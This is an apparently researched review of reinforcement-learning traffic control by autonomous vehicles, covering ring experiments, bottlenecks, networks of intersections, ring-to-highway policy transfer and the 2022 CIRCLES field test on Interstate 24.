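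A year after the first experiments, Vinitsky, Kreidieh and colleagues ran several learning algorithms on the same kind of track in *Benchmarks for Reinforcement Learning in Mixed Autonomy Traffic*. Human drivers averaged 4.2 m/s. The best algorithm reached 8.2 m/s with one AV, again close to the estimated limit, but only 6.4 m/s with seven AVs and 6.0 m/s with 14.

More automation cannot lower the best achievable speed, since the extra AVs could copy the human drivers they replaced. Speed therefore declines because a good policy is much harder to find for 14 cars than for one. With every car automated, the cars reached 6.0 m/s here and 14 m/s in the *Flow* article, which suggests that weaving is sensitive to the details of training. Snaking is much more consistent across the experiments.

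### A crossing, a ramp and a bottleneck

Yan and colleagues applied their method to three short open roads, which cars enter at one end and leave at the other. The reward on these roads was throughput, the number of cars that get through. Each AV observed only nearby vehicles, and at each step it could accelerate at a fixed rate, coast, or brake at a fixed rate. They found that several AVs coordinated better with these three options than when they could choose their acceleration freely.

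| Road | Layout | AVs | Human drivers only | With trained AVs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection | Two single-lane roads, straight traffic only | 33% of all vehicles | Cars alternate one by one | Groups cross in turn, opposite directions together |
| Highway ramp | Ramp joins a single-lane highway | 10% of highway vehicles, none on the ramp | Merging cars set off stop-and-go waves | AVs hold back highway traffic before the merge |
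| Highway bottleneck | Four lanes narrow to two, then one | 20% of all vehicles | Cars alternate at a near stop when traffic is heavy | Groups pass the merge in turn |

The IDM helps explain why all of these behaviours work. In a moving line of simulated drivers with the settings in *Flow*, a car passes a given point every 1 + 7/v seconds, where v is the speed in m/s and 7 m is the car's length plus its standstill gap. That is one car every 4.5 seconds at 2 m/s, and one every 1.9 seconds at 8 m/s. A shared stretch of road carries more traffic if cars are already moving when they reach it, so it helps to make them wait farther back, or to let them through in groups that don't have to stop for each other.

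At the intersection, the AVs learned to alternate less often and to synchronise with AVs coming the other way, much as an adaptive traffic signal would. With a third of the cars automated, an AV has on average two human drivers behind it, who stop when it stops and can follow it through when it goes. Yan and colleagues tried to reproduce this behaviour with a hand-written rule that gave each direction a fixed share of time, with timings tuned separately for every level of traffic. The rule sometimes lapsed into one-by-one alternation and did not match the learned policy.

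The AVs' behaviour near the ramp resembles ramp metering, in which a traffic light releases cars from the ramp a few at a time, but these AVs drive on the highway and meter its traffic instead. They slow it well before the merge, which leaves room for ramp cars to join at a higher speed. A simple rule with a single target speed for every level of traffic performed about as well as the learned policy, but it needed to know how congested the road ahead was, which the learned AVs could not observe directly. Kreidieh and colleagues applied policies they had trained on rings to a similar merge.

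At the bottleneck, human drivers from neighbouring lanes can merge without slowing as long as fewer than about 2,200 vehicles arrive per hour. Above that, they slow almost to a stop before the merge and take turns, which reduces throughput. Engineers call this loss "capacity drop". By the formula above, a single lane carries 2,200 cars an hour only if they move at 11 m/s or faster. Once cars slow below that speed, fewer get through than arrive, and the queue remains until the inflow falls.

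The trained AVs did not intervene in light traffic. In heavy traffic, they let a group of cars pass from one lane and then a group from the other. The rule that Yan and colleagues derived from this behaviour makes an AV stop near the merge if the car just behind it in the neighbouring lane is human-driven and close to the merge. The AV then waits until the car next to it is another AV. The rule did about as well as the learned policy except at 2,200 vehicles an hour, where capacity drop sets in and the policy did better.

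Across all six road systems, the learned policies typically improved on human driving by 15 to 60 per cent. Two features of the open-road simulations make any controller look better than it is. When two cars collide despite SUMO's safety checks, the simulator removes them, so a crash lowers the policy's car count by two but doesn't block the road. The simulator also drops any car that cannot enter because its lane is full, so no cars queue outside the simulated road.

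Yan and colleagues did not let any vehicle change lanes, so all three behaviours also depend on human drivers being unable to pass a waiting AV. On a road with a second lane, real drivers might lose patience and pass an AV that stops with open road ahead.

### Bottlenecks, before and since

Vinitsky, Parvate and colleagues used learning cars to relieve a bottleneck before Yan and colleagues did. In *Lagrangian Control through Deep-RL* (2018), they raised the outflow of a small model of the Bay Bridge with only 10 per cent AVs. They presented the cars as a replacement for ramp meters, which are expensive to maintain. "Lagrangian" here means control from points that move with the traffic, rather than from a fixed point like a ramp meter. They let the AVs act only on selected stretches of road before the bottleneck, which steered them towards metering. Yan and colleagues did not restrict the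 AVs this way and got similar results on average, with higher throughput at inflows up to 2,200 vehicles an hour and lower from 2,300.

In 2020, Vinitsky and colleagues replaced the single central controller with AVs that each chose their own actions. Without AVs, the simulated bridge let through about 1,550 vehicles an hour once it had clogged. With AVs that observed nearby vehicles and received the number of cars in the bottleneck and average speeds along the road, outflow reached 1,817 with 5 per cent AVs and 2,034 with 40 per cent. Removing the roadside information reduced outflow by about 100 vehicles an hour when 10 per cent of vehicles were AVs.

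They also compared their AVs with a traffic light that adjusts its red time to the number of cars in the bottleneck. The AVs matched it only when they made up 40 per cent of the traffic. The light needs no AVs, but someone has to install it, whereas the AVs could use their existing cruise control.

A policy trained at one share of AVs did worse at another because the number of human drivers following each AV changes. About nine follow each AV if 10 per cent of the cars are automated, and four if 20 per cent are. Suppose the bottleneck clogs when more than 11 cars are in it. At a 10 per cent share, two AVs and their followers make 20 cars, so one group must wait until the other is nearly through. At 20 per cent, they make ten and can go together. A policy trained with few AVs is therefore too cautious when there are many, while one trained with many lets in too many cars when there are few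 and causes a jam. Training on a random share between 5 and 40 per cent produced a single policy that let through about 1,850 vehicles an hour whatever the share.

The team also switched lane changing back on without retraining. At low shares of AVs, outflow fell sharply because drivers moved into the lane in front of an AV as soon as it let traffic go, which undid its control of the inflow. With more AVs, another one soon arrived to take over. Simulated cars change lanes instantly, which may exaggerate the problem. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest painting lines that forbid lane changes at the bottleneck.

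Some later work on highway bottlenecks has moved away from trained policies, but Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) still used reinforcement learning in *A Multi-Agent Rollout Approach for Highway Bottleneck Decongestion in Mixed Autonomy*. They improved the AVs' policies one at a time, because learning becomes unstable when all the agents change at once. The reward was the average speed in a 1,000 m zone before the point where Shanghai's Shenhai Highway narrows from three lanes to two. They added a time penalty so that AVs could not collect reward by slowing or stopping outside the zone. With 10 per cent AVs, average travel time fell by 9.42 per cent.

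*Optimizing Highway Traffic Flow in Mixed Autonomy* (Liu, Xie and Xiong, 2025) also takes the AVs one at a time, but replaces training with calculation. Each AV uses equations for traffic density to predict how crowded the road will be over the next seven seconds, then chooses speeds that minimise the total time all vehicles spend on it. The AV that can influence traffic most goes first, and each AV takes the others' latest plans as given. The method is called a truncated rollout because it simulates the consequences of a plan before choosing it, and stops the simulation when looking further ahead would change little.

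Deciding in sequence greatly reduces computation. If eight AVs each choose among ten speeds at each of seven steps, there are 10⁵⁶ joint plans, but one pass through the AVs in turn requires evaluating at most 80 million plans.

Their test was a SUMO simulation of a section of the Hujin Expressway in Shanghai that narrows from three lanes to two. Traffic was 2,000 vehicles an hour, 15 per cent of them AVs, and the AVs coordinated within a 2,100 m zone.

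| Method | Average travel time (s) | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| No control | 191.54 | – |
| Learned policies (MAPPO) | 169.95 | 11.27% |
| Learned policies, updated in sequence (HAPPO) | 168.39 | 12.09% |
| Optimisation, each AV separately | 166.20 | 13.23% |
| Optimisation, all AVs jointly | 165.94 | 13.37% |
| Truncated rollout | 158.43 | 17.29% |

The learned policies came last. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the policies' dependence on a number of agents fixed in training, while the number of AVs in the zone changes constantly. This is less of a problem for Yan and colleagues' approach, in which AVs share one network and observe only their surroundings, so the same policy works for any number of cars. A comparison with such a policy would better show what learning can do here.

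The rollout method also needs the density of every stretch of road and the other AVs' plans, delivered by radio without delay. Learned policies can work without this information. The method's AVs cannot change lanes. The benefit levelled off when about 15 per cent of vehicles were AVs, a share Liu and colleagues suggest as a target for traffic managers.

### Networks of crossings

Two studies from December 2025 extended learned control to networks of many crossings. In both, an AV follows the IDM until it comes within 30 m of a crossing without signals, then chooses whether to stop or go. All AVs share one policy, and when an AV stops, the human drivers behind it have to wait.

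*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Mixed Traffic Control* covers the 18 Colorado Springs intersections with AV shares of 40 to 90 per cent, far above the one car in 22 that is enough on a ring. The reward is local:

reward = (own-queue term) − 0.2 · (variance of queue lengths) − 0.5 · (threat score, if the AV goes)

The own-queue term rewards the AV for going and penalizes it for stopping, by an amount that grows with the waiting time of its own queue. The variance term discourages AVs from clearing a busy road while vehicles on a quiet one wait. The threat score measures how many vehicles are about to enter the crossing on conflicting paths. If the AV chooses to go when that would be unsafe, a built-in safety rule overrides it and the reward falls by a further 1.

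The study also tested a routing scheme that spreads AVs around the network. A coordinator broadcasts a map on which roads with too few AVs appear shorter than they are, and AVs may detour along these roads if this lengthens the trip by no more than 20 per cent. In the table, "starvation" is the longest continuous period during the 500-second measurement in which the average wait on some approach stayed above 60 seconds.

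| Control | Average wait (s) | Starvation (s) | "Go" choices overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signals, no AVs | 7.09 | 500.0 | – |
| 40% AVs | 5.69 | 242.5 | 15.69% |
| 40% AVs with routing | 5.85 | 281.0 | 19.97% |
| 90% AVs | 3.71 | 139.5 | 2.85% |
| 90% AVs with routing | 3.34 | 69.7 | 2.62% |

The trained AVs shortened waits at every share tested, and the network completed 11 to 20 per cent more trips with learned control than with signals. But the signals were a weak baseline, because their fixed timings gave at least one approach too little green time throughout the measurement. On the simulated Bay Bridge, where the signal responded to traffic, AVs needed a 40 per cent share to match it.

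The conflict rate in the last column measures how often the policy would have driven into danger if the safety rule had not stepped in, so it is not a count of crashes. With 50 per cent AVs, it was 20.67 per cent, or about one "go" in five. The headline 86 per cent reduction was measured against an earlier learned controller, with 90 per cent AVs in both cases. With 40 per cent AVs, the reduction was only 5 per cent, and routing raised the conflict rate because sending some of the few AVs to one crossing left another short.

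Fan (2025), in *Analyzing Collision Rates in Large-Scale Mixed Traffic Control via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, counted actual simulated collisions. The network has 14 intersections, some with fixed-time signals and others where AVs regulate the traffic. Each run lasts 1,000 seconds, with 7,897 vehicles or, in a lighter version, 5,911. The reward combines the waiting time in a lane with a penalty for collisions. (As printed, two minus signs cancel and the formula would reward collisions, presumably a slip.) The collision rate is the share of vehicles involved in at least one collision. With 7,897 vehicles it was:

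| Share of AVs | 12 AV-controlled crossings, 2 signals | 4 AV-controlled crossings, 10 signals | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.58% | 3.14% | 6.89% |
| 40% | 0.67% | 3.39% | 4.43% |
| 60% | 0.88% | 2.48% | 3.92% |
| 80% | 0.60% | 1.06% | 2.82% |

Fan concludes that crossings under AV control are safer than crossings with signals. The trend in the table supports this within the simulation, but the comparison is hard to apply to real roads. Signals make conflicting streams cross at different times, so a network with ten of them would normally have fewer collisions at its crossings than one with two. There were more in the simulation, which suggests that much of the count depends on how the simulator handles signalled crossings. The baseline also isn't purely human traffic, since its collision rate falls as the share of AVs rises.

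The other changes had mixed effects. Cutting traffic to 5,911 vehicles usually reduced collisions, but with eight AV-controlled crossings and 60 per cent AVs the collision rate rose from 0.63 to 1.03 per cent. Replacing every left turn with straight-ahead traffic, a standard way to remove conflicts, lowered the rate in most layouts. With ten AV-controlled crossings, however, it raised the rate at every share of AVs, and at 80 per cent AVs the rate more than doubled, from 0.59 to 1.33 per cent.

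Absolute collision rates are high even where the trend is favourable. In the network with 12 AV-controlled crossings, 80 per cent AVs and full traffic, about 47 vehicles were involved in collisions in less than 17 minutes.

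## Moving ring-trained policies to a simulated highway

Researchers trained and tested the AVs at crossings and bottlenecks on the same kinds of road. Training on a ring and driving elsewhere would take much less computation. Learning needs millions of samples, which a general-purpose simulator like SUMO produces slowly, whereas simulating a single-lane ring takes only a few equations per car. The reward is also easy to write for a ring because the target, uniform flow, is known. Kreidieh and colleagues note these advantages but argue that the behaviours learned on the 2017 rings "lend little insight" into how cars should drive on real, large networks.

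They give two reasons. On a small ring, the effects of an AV's actions travel around to the cars in front of it, which cannot happen on a highway. And on a single lane, no cars cut in.

### A loop that highways lack

When an AV on a 22-car ring brakes, the slowdown passes back from driver to driver and reaches the car in front of the AV about 25 seconds later. The AV therefore has some control over that car. On a highway, the slowdown keeps moving backwards and never returns to the AV, so the AV cannot influence the traffic ahead of it.

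Zheng and colleagues defend the ring because it corresponds to an infinitely long straight road on which the traffic pattern repeats. A 22-car ring with one AV is then an endless line of cars in which every 22nd car is an AV and all the AVs make the same move at the same time. If AVs made up 5 per cent of highway traffic, they would be about as far apart on average, but they would not act in unison.

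Kreidieh (2022) explains in the Berkeley dissertation *Efficient Learning Methods for Mixed Autonomy Traffic* that waves also arise differently on rings and highways. On a ring, a wave can circulate forever without a cause. On a finite stretch of open road, every wave eventually leaves at the upstream end, so lasting congestion needs something that keeps producing new waves, such as an on-ramp. An AV on a ring can remove the wave and then close the gap to the car ahead, as the learning car in *Flow* appears to have done. An AV that does this on a highway has no room left to absorb the next wave.

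*Virtual Rings on Highways* describes how to recreate the ring's feedback loop on a straight road. A human-driven car some way behind the AV broadcasts its speed by radio, and the AV responds to that car as well as to its leader. With this setup, when the first car in a simulated line braked, the last car lost less speed than the first. On a ring, a learning agent gets this feedback without radio, but on a straight road at least one other car needs radio equipment.

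### Cars that cut in

On a road with several lanes, cars can cut into the long gaps that wave-smoothing AVs keep. The University of Western Australia's *Driverless vehicles could create more traffic congestion* (2021) describes simulations in which researchers reproduced Stern and colleagues' field results for FollowerStopper, then added a second lane. The longer gaps in front of the FollowerStopper cars led human drivers to cut in more often, which triggered new stop-and-go waves.

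A single-lane ring also exposes the AV to few disturbances. In most of the ring experiments, the only ones are the wave itself and small random noise. *Impact of Disturbances on Mixed Traffic Control with Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) proves that some speed disturbances can destabilise a ring that one AV controls. These disturbances act on a part of the system that the AV cannot influence and that does not settle by itself, so their effects can build up.

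### From a ring to a merge

Kreidieh, Cathy Wu and Bayen had already moved a policy from a ring to an open road in 2018, in an experiment that Kreidieh also describes in the dissertation. The open road was a 700 m stretch of single-lane highway with an on-ramp. The highway received 2,000 cars an hour and the ramp added only 100, but the merging cars set off waves that cut the flow to 1,604 cars an hour.

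The team designed a ring to resemble this road. It was 1,400 m long and held 50 cars, about the same density as the highway. To imitate merging, the simulation disturbed the car closest to a fixed point as often as cars arrived from the ramp. The AVs followed the learned policy on half of the ring and drove like human drivers on the other half, because on the highway AVs would keep entering and leaving the controlled stretch. One central policy chose the accelerations of all the AVs. The reward favoured speeds close to 25 m/s and penalised time gaps of less than a second.

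With every tenth car automated, the waves on the highway almost disappeared. Throughput rose by 13 per cent, to about 1,810 cars an hour, recovering roughly half of the loss caused by the waves. When a wave formed near the merge, the AVs slowed or stopped near the start of the stretch and held back the traffic behind them until the jam had partly cleared. This works like a ramp meter, although the policy had no information about where the merge was. Cars also moved almost twice as fast on average, but this figure presumably excludes any delay to cars waiting to enter the 700 m stretch.

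(According to the dissertation, the AVs kept the density at about 0.36 cars per metre, which would mean one car every 2.8 m. The intended figure is presumably 0.036, the density of the ring.)

The team trained a policy on the ring, then moved it to the highway and continued training it there. The policy did better than human drivers before any further training, and its performance did not drop sharply when training resumed. Kreidieh concludes that the two roads are similar enough for a ring policy to be a useful starting point on the highway.

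This seems to contradict the sceptical claim of 2022, but the 2018 ring, unlike those in the 2017 experiments, was long enough to hold several AVs and had regular traffic disturbances. The highway had only one lane, so vehicles could not overtake or cut in. Kreidieh and colleagues say that the 2018 method had limited success in producing useful strategies for multi-lane highways.

### Growing the ring in stages

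To weaken the loop, Kreidieh and colleagues trained on longer rings with more AVs. Each ring had 250 to 360 m of road per AV, so a ring with four AVs was 1,000 to 1,440 m long. They drew a new length from this range at the start of every run. The uniform-flow speed on these rings was 5 to 10 m/s, so the formula for uniform flow gives about 21 cars for every AV.

All the AVs used the same neural network. Each observed only its own speed, its leader's speed and the gap between them, at five recent moments, and chose its own acceleration. Each also received the local reward described earlier, for driving steadily at the uniform-flow speed.

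Training AVs from scratch on a long ring is difficult. A wave takes about 25 seconds to go round a ring with one AV, and about 100 seconds to go round a ring four times as long. The training gave each step's reward 0.99 times the weight of the previous step's. If the AVs act at every 0.2-second step of the simulation, a reward 25 seconds away has 28 per cent of the weight of an immediate one, and a reward 100 seconds away has less than 1 per cent. The AVs also learn at the same time, so the traffic each one meets keeps changing. Kreidieh and colleagues found that the outcome on long rings depended heavily on the network's initial settings.

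They therefore used a curriculum, a series of training tasks of increasing difficulty:

1. Train one AV on a ring of 250 to 360 m, which is fairly easy.
2. Give the resulting network to two AVs on a ring twice as long, and continue training.
3. Give the result to three AVs on a ring three times as long, and continue training again.
4. Repeat with four AVs on a ring four times as long, and train until the end.

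Kreidieh and colleagues scored each policy by dividing the cars' average speed by the uniform-flow speed, so that 1 is ideal, and averaged the results over five training runs. On short rings, the policies did well without the curriculum. On longer ones, policies trained from scratch left many waves in place, while those trained in stages still scored close to 1. The curriculum improved the score by up to 10 per cent over training from scratch on the same ring.

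### Simulating lane changes on one lane

To prepare the AVs for cut-ins without simulating a second lane, Kreidieh and colleagues made cars appear and disappear on the ring at random. A new car enters midway between two others at the average speed of the traffic, so the driver behind it suddenly has at most half the gap. Cars can enter only where there is enough room. The chance of an event for each eligible car is

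probability = (expected number of events per step) / (number of cars that could safely be involved)

They set the expected number from the average rate of lane changes on the simulated highway without AVs, and trained separate policies at half, one, two and four times that rate.

The events are deliberately crude, because a detailed model of lane changing would need data and could be wrong in ways that the AV would learn to rely on. Training with random events, which machine learning researchers call domain randomisation, forces the AV to cope with whatever happens.

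But random events leave out the effect that the Western Australian researchers observed. On the training ring, every gap above the safe minimum is equally likely to receive a new car, so keeping an even longer gap does not attract more cars to the AV. The AV can therefore learn to expect cut-ins, but not that its own driving can cause them.

Lane changes made the task harder, so slightly more waves remained on the rings. The curriculum also helped more when there were lane changes.

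### A simulated mile of Interstate 210

Kreidieh and colleagues tested the policies, without retraining them, on the simulated mile of the I-210 in Los Angeles, a multi-lane stretch where restricted outflow at the far end causes stop-and-go waves. They simulated an hour of traffic to let congestion develop, then replaced 5 per cent of the vehicles with AVs and ran the simulation for another ten minutes. They scored each policy by the average time vehicles spent at a standstill.

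Both changes to the ring helped. Policies from longer rings reduced the time vehicles spent stopped, and most of this gain came from adding a second AV, while a third and fourth added little. Kreidieh and colleagues take the gain from the second AV to mean that AVs largely cancel the effect of the loop for one another. On a ring with one AV, only human drivers have responded to the traffic arriving from ahead since it left that same AV, whereas with two, another AV has already responded to it.

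Including lane changes in training made an even more visible difference to how the AVs drove. Policies trained without them did not keep enough distance from the car ahead to deal with approaching waves, so the AVs periodically passed waves on to the traffic behind. Policies trained with lane changes removed the great majority of the waves.

Training with more frequent lane changes further reduced the time spent stopped, but AVs trained at four times the real rate became too cautious. They left large gaps even where the road was largely uncongested, which lowered average speed and throughput. Kreidieh and colleagues conclude that the rate of lane changes in training does not have to match the real rate exactly, but should not be far above it.

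The result at four times the real rate also shows a weakness of measuring time stopped. A car crawling at walking pace counts as moving, so an AV can reduce the time stopped by holding everyone to a slow, steady speed. That policy would have ranked lower on average speed or throughput alone.

The test supports the doubts about small rings, since the policies closest to the early experiments transferred badly. But those policies had a different reward from the 2017 policies and received more observations. The test also covers only wave smoothing, not platoons, lane balancing or group passage through a crossing, so the evidence that those behaviours "lend little insight" is indirect.

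Kreidieh and colleagues also show that a ring can teach a usable policy. The AVs that worked on the I-210 had trained only on single-lane rings. They used much the same observations as the car in *Flow* and the same basic method of keeping room ahead to absorb the wave. The changes to the ring mainly taught them to keep that room when the traffic ahead was smooth, because a car could cut in at any time. Policies trained on ordinary rings did not learn this, probably because a wave there does not return once the AV has removed it.

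It is uncertain how far the success extends, because the test was short and simple. A jam moving backwards at 15 to 20 km/h takes about 5 to 6.5 minutes to travel a mile, so ten minutes allows only about two such trips. On a longer road, a wave the AVs had only weakened could have grown again among the drivers farther back. The measure also covers only that mile, so it would not include any delay the AVs pushed further upstream.

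Kreidieh and colleagues set the IDM on their rings to match the study that supplied the I-210 simulation, so the AVs probably met simulated drivers much like those they had trained with. The experiment therefore tests the policies on a new road more than with new drivers. *Understanding traffic flow evolution in mixed autonomy traffic* (Lyu, Guo and Roncoli, 2026) cites earlier work showing that treating all drivers as identical can overestimate string instability. If that happens here, waves form more readily on the simulated highway than on a real one, and the AVs can improve traffic more by removing them.

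### Ring tests with recorded driving

Another line of work kept the small ring but made the drivers more realistic. Real drivers brake and accelerate hard much more often than those simulated with the IDM. *EnduRL* compared the IDM with 172,000 accelerations from four hours of recorded traffic on a 6.75 km stretch of I-24. Even with random noise, 92 per cent of the IDM's accelerations were between −0.5 and 0.5 m/s², compared with 68 per cent of the recorded ones. The rest of the recorded accelerations ranged up to 3 m/s² in either direction.

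In the tests, the AVs first had time to smooth the traffic on a 22-car ring about 260 m long. Over the next six minutes, each human-driven car suddenly braked or accelerated between 10 and 30 times, at random strengths of up to 3 m/s². Stronger braking and acceleration usually lasted less time, as they did on I-24.

In *CARL*, Poudel, Li and Li (2024) refined this method by training a small neural network to copy what drivers on I-24 did at similar speeds and gaps. The network sets the strength of the action when a driver is less than 5 m from the car ahead. At longer gaps, the strength is still random.

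Poudel and colleagues then rebuilt the one-car policy from *Flow*, matching to within 1 per cent its original average speed and the time it took to smooth the traffic. With this policy, traffic on the ring averaged 4.88 m/s before the disturbances and 3.35 m/s once they began. With a new policy that they trained for efficiency, traffic was slower at first, at 4.37 m/s, but fell only to 3.95 m/s.

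The table gives the number of cars passing per hour during the disturbances. With human drivers only, it was 988.

| Controller | 5% AVs | 20% AVs | 40% AVs | 60% AVs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt *Flow* policy | 1,048 | 791 | 456 | 556 |
| FollowerStopper | 1,283 | 1,344 | 1,323 | 1,124 |
| PI with saturation | 1,343 | 1,328 | 1,294 | 1,264 |
| New efficiency policy | 1,242 | 1,336 | 1,430 | 1,473 |

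With one AV, the *Flow* policy improved on human driving by 6 per cent, less than its variation between runs. The two hand-written controllers improved on human driving by 30 and 36 per cent. In the original experiment, the learned policy had kept traffic faster than both controllers did. Its advantage therefore depended on undisturbed, IDM-driven traffic, on untuned hand-written rules, or on both. *EnduRL* reports that on a ring without the added disturbances, FollowerStopper reached 5.20 m/s and the *Flow* policy 5.25 m/s, so they differed little even before the drivers changed.

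At higher shares of AVs, the *Flow* policy was far worse than human driving. Poudel and colleagues placed the AVs one behind another, so they were following copies of a policy that had been trained as the only AV among human drivers. If each AV leaves a gap to absorb waves, a string of them takes up most of the ring, which may explain the poor result. Kreidieh and colleagues avoided this problem by training up to four AVs together.

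The new policy's advantage over the *Flow* policy comes partly from its training and partly from a classifier, a network that uses the cars up to 55 m ahead to predict whether congestion will be forming or clearing one second later. The *Flow* policy observes only the car directly ahead.

The disturbances may also be harsher than the driving they represent. When their strength is random, only a sixth of them fall between −0.5 and 0.5 m/s², compared with two thirds of the recorded accelerations. The cars follow the IDM between disturbances, which adds many gentle accelerations, so the overall distribution could still be close to that on I-24. But the disturbances occur at random, whereas real drivers usually brake for a reason that an AV could sometimes anticipate.

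Poudel and colleagues also measured safety by the time to collision, the time until two cars would hit each other if neither changed speed. The worst value was 1.82 seconds for human drivers and 2.39 seconds for the *Flow* policy. For a second new policy, trained for safety, it was 7.95 seconds, above the 4-second threshold that many warning systems use, but this policy drove more slowly, averaging 3.31 m/s during the disturbances.

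These tests change the drivers but still use the single-lane, 22-car loop. The I-210 test uses a different road, but its human drivers still follow the IDM, so neither shows how a ring-trained policy would perform with realistic drivers and realistic lane changes at the same time.

Automated cars not trained to help traffic also look less promising in recorded driving. Lyu and colleagues fitted the IDM to recordings of human-driven and automated cars, with separate settings for each combination of follower and leader and for different traffic conditions. In their ring simulations, automated cars raised the road's capacity at medium and high speeds, but fully automated traffic had the lowest flow in congestion. Automated followers were also more likely than human ones to amplify slow changes of speed under most conditions, and clusters of them strengthened the effect. The ring experiments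 show what automated cars could do with a suitable policy, which may be very different from what those already on the road do.

### Learning from an expert instead of a ring

Kreidieh also worked on an approach that needs no ring. In *Learning energy-efficient driving behaviors by imitating experts* (2022), AVs on a simulated multi-lane highway learn by imitating FollowerStopper, with its target speed set to the speed of the traffic downstream. AVs that drive at this speed hold back the cars behind them and prevent a dense queue from forming. A car cannot measure the downstream speed with its own sensors, so the learning AVs copy FollowerStopper's actions using only what they can sense around them.

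Kreidieh's dissertation tests a similar method against recorded driving. In each of ten simulations, the lead car repeats the speeds recorded on a real drive on I-24 during the morning peak, and simulated human drivers and AVs follow it. The AVs that imitated the teacher increased the cars' average fuel economy by 14.5 per cent compared with simulated human drivers alone, but themselves covered 1.7 per cent less distance. On the three drives with heavy congestion, the gain averaged 16.4 per cent.

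## Learned traffic smoothing with real cars and real drivers

The simulated drivers in these tests follow a formula, even behind a recorded lead car. In September 2026 Fraunhofer ITWM, a German institute for applied mathematics, announced driving-simulator studies in which people replace those simulated drivers. Benjamin Seibold, a mathematician at Temple University who also worked on the ring experiment with real cars, is a guest researcher on the project.

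One vehicle can be enough to calm traffic, but only under certain conditions, according to *Forschen gegen den Phantomstau* (2026) from the German science news service idw. That finding, which idw refers to in its headline, comes from earlier analyses. The simulator studies examine how human driving, vehicle automation and traffic flow affect one another, and how automated cars, assistance systems and drivers themselves could prevent jams that have no visible cause.

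A simulator suits this question because researchers can show every participant the same wave and the same smoothing car. But participants don't face the risks that following too closely or cutting in would carry on a real highway. Seibold helped lead a test on a real highway in 2022.

### A hundred cars on Interstate 24

The CIRCLES consortium (Congestion Impacts Reduction via CAV-in-the-loop Lagrangian Energy Smoothing, where CAV means connected automated vehicle) ran the test near Nashville from 14 to 18 November 2022. Its members included Bayen, Kreidieh and Vinitsky, who had worked on the ring experiments. *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the whole system and its first results. *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024) focuses on the learned controllers and describes the test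 as the largest, as of 2023, of automated vehicles designed to smooth traffic.

The team fitted 100 cars, 97 of them Nissan Rogues, with modified cruise control. It hired more than 150 drivers, including people from local colleges, security guards, delivery drivers and relatives of team members. The drivers steered, kept to an assigned lane and used the modified cruise control whenever they were in that lane. From 6:00 each morning they joined the commuters heading into Nashville, then looped back and repeated the trip. The team used two overlapping loops because a single loop might have caused a queue on an exit ramp to back up onto the highway.

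Nice, Bunting and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Mixed Autonomy Traffic Control*, estimate the penetration rate for the Friday. One test car passed a given point about every 22 seconds, in traffic of 6,000 to 8,000 vehicles an hour. That is 2.0 to 2.7 per cent of the traffic in all four lanes, or 2.7 to 3.6 per cent in the three lanes the test cars used. Not all of the test cars were smoothing traffic, and at most 58 were heading into the city with the controller on at the same time.

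Stern and colleagues had one controlled car on a 260 m ring, or about six per mile of lane. The highway test had at most 58 controlled cars on a five-mile stretch with three lanes, or about four per mile of lane, although they sometimes bunched together. Nice and colleagues also compare the two densities, but warn that little about a highway can be concluded directly from the ring's figure.

### Training behind a recorded car

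The learned controller trained in a simulator on recorded highway drives instead of a ring. The team had recorded the speed of an instrumented car ten times a second along 14.5 km of I-24. For training they mostly used 60 drives towards Nashville, which total 772 km and 8.8 hours. In the simulator, the first car in a single lane repeats one of these drives, the learning car follows it, and a line of IDM drivers follows the learning car. Lee and colleagues set the IDM so that waves grow as they pass back along the line.

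The recorded car repeats its original drive whatever happens behind it, which removes the feedback that Kreidieh and colleagues criticised in small rings. It also keeps bringing new waves, as congestion on a highway does.

The simulation still has only one lane, but it runs at about 2,000 steps a second. Lee and colleagues chose it over a full simulation of the highway because the full version would have to model thousands of vehicles in congestion.

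The average speed in the recordings is about 88 km/h, so much of the data contains no waves. Lee and colleagues kept the fast stretches because cars often speed up right after a jam, and the controller has to handle that change.

The table compares this set-up with the one-car ring in *Flow*.

| | Ring in *Flow* | I-24 cruise-control policy |
|---|---|---|
| Training road | Closed ring of 220–270 m | Open lane behind a recorded car |
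| Other drivers | 21 IDM drivers, ahead and behind | One recorded driver ahead, IDM drivers behind |
| Observations | Own speed, gap, leader's relative speed | Own speed, target speed from a server, whether there is a car within about 80 m ahead, current cruise settings |
| Action | Acceleration | Cruise control's speed and gap settings |
| Reward | Average speed of all cars, minus a penalty for accelerating | Penalties for fuel use, accelerating, missing the target speed and gaps outside a set range |
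| Safety | Checks in SUMO and *Flow* | Limits on the speed setting, plus the car's own cruise control |

The highway policy was still trained one learner at a time, on a single lane with string-unstable IDM drivers and a penalty for accelerating. It no longer drove on a closed loop, had average speed as its goal or controlled acceleration directly.

### The target speed

The policy observes less of its surroundings than the car on the ring did. The Rogue has a radar that measures the gap to the car ahead, but the team could not read these measurements on every model in the fleet. So the policy gets only a yes-or-no signal for whether there is a vehicle ahead, the same signal that lights up a small car icon on the dashboard.

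In exchange, it receives information that no single car could gather. A central server called the Speed Planner estimates traffic speeds along the highway and sends each car a target speed. One of its sources is the traffic-data company INRIX, which publishes average speeds for stretches of about half a mile, but these figures are about three minutes old when they arrive. A wave moving backwards at 15 to 20 km/h travels 750 to 1,000 m in that time, so its position in the data can be off by a whole stretch. The server therefore predicts current speeds from the older ones and corrects them with readings the test cars send every second.

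It then computes the target at position x as the average speed over the next w metres of road:

target(x) = average of the estimated speeds between x and x + w

Suppose w is 1,000 m, traffic around the car moves at 25 m/s, and a jam moving at 5 m/s begins 500 m ahead. The target speed is then 15 m/s. A car that follows this target slows down well before the jam and opens a gap that gives it room to absorb the wave.

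The PI controller on the Arizona ring also aimed for an average speed, but it calculated that average from the car's own speed over the last lap. This works on a ring because the car keeps driving in the same traffic. On a highway, a car's past speed is a poor guide to a jam it has not reached, so the average has to come from other data.

The server also looks for standing bottlenecks, where traffic slows at a fixed place, and adds a zone before each one where the test cars slow down. The design of this zone also comes from reinforcement learning, so the system has one learned part on the server and another in the car.

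### The reward and the cruise control

At each step the car's policy receives

reward = 1 − c₁·(acceleration)² − c₂·(own speed − target speed)² − c₃·(average fuel use) − c₄·(1 if the gap is outside the allowed range, otherwise 0)

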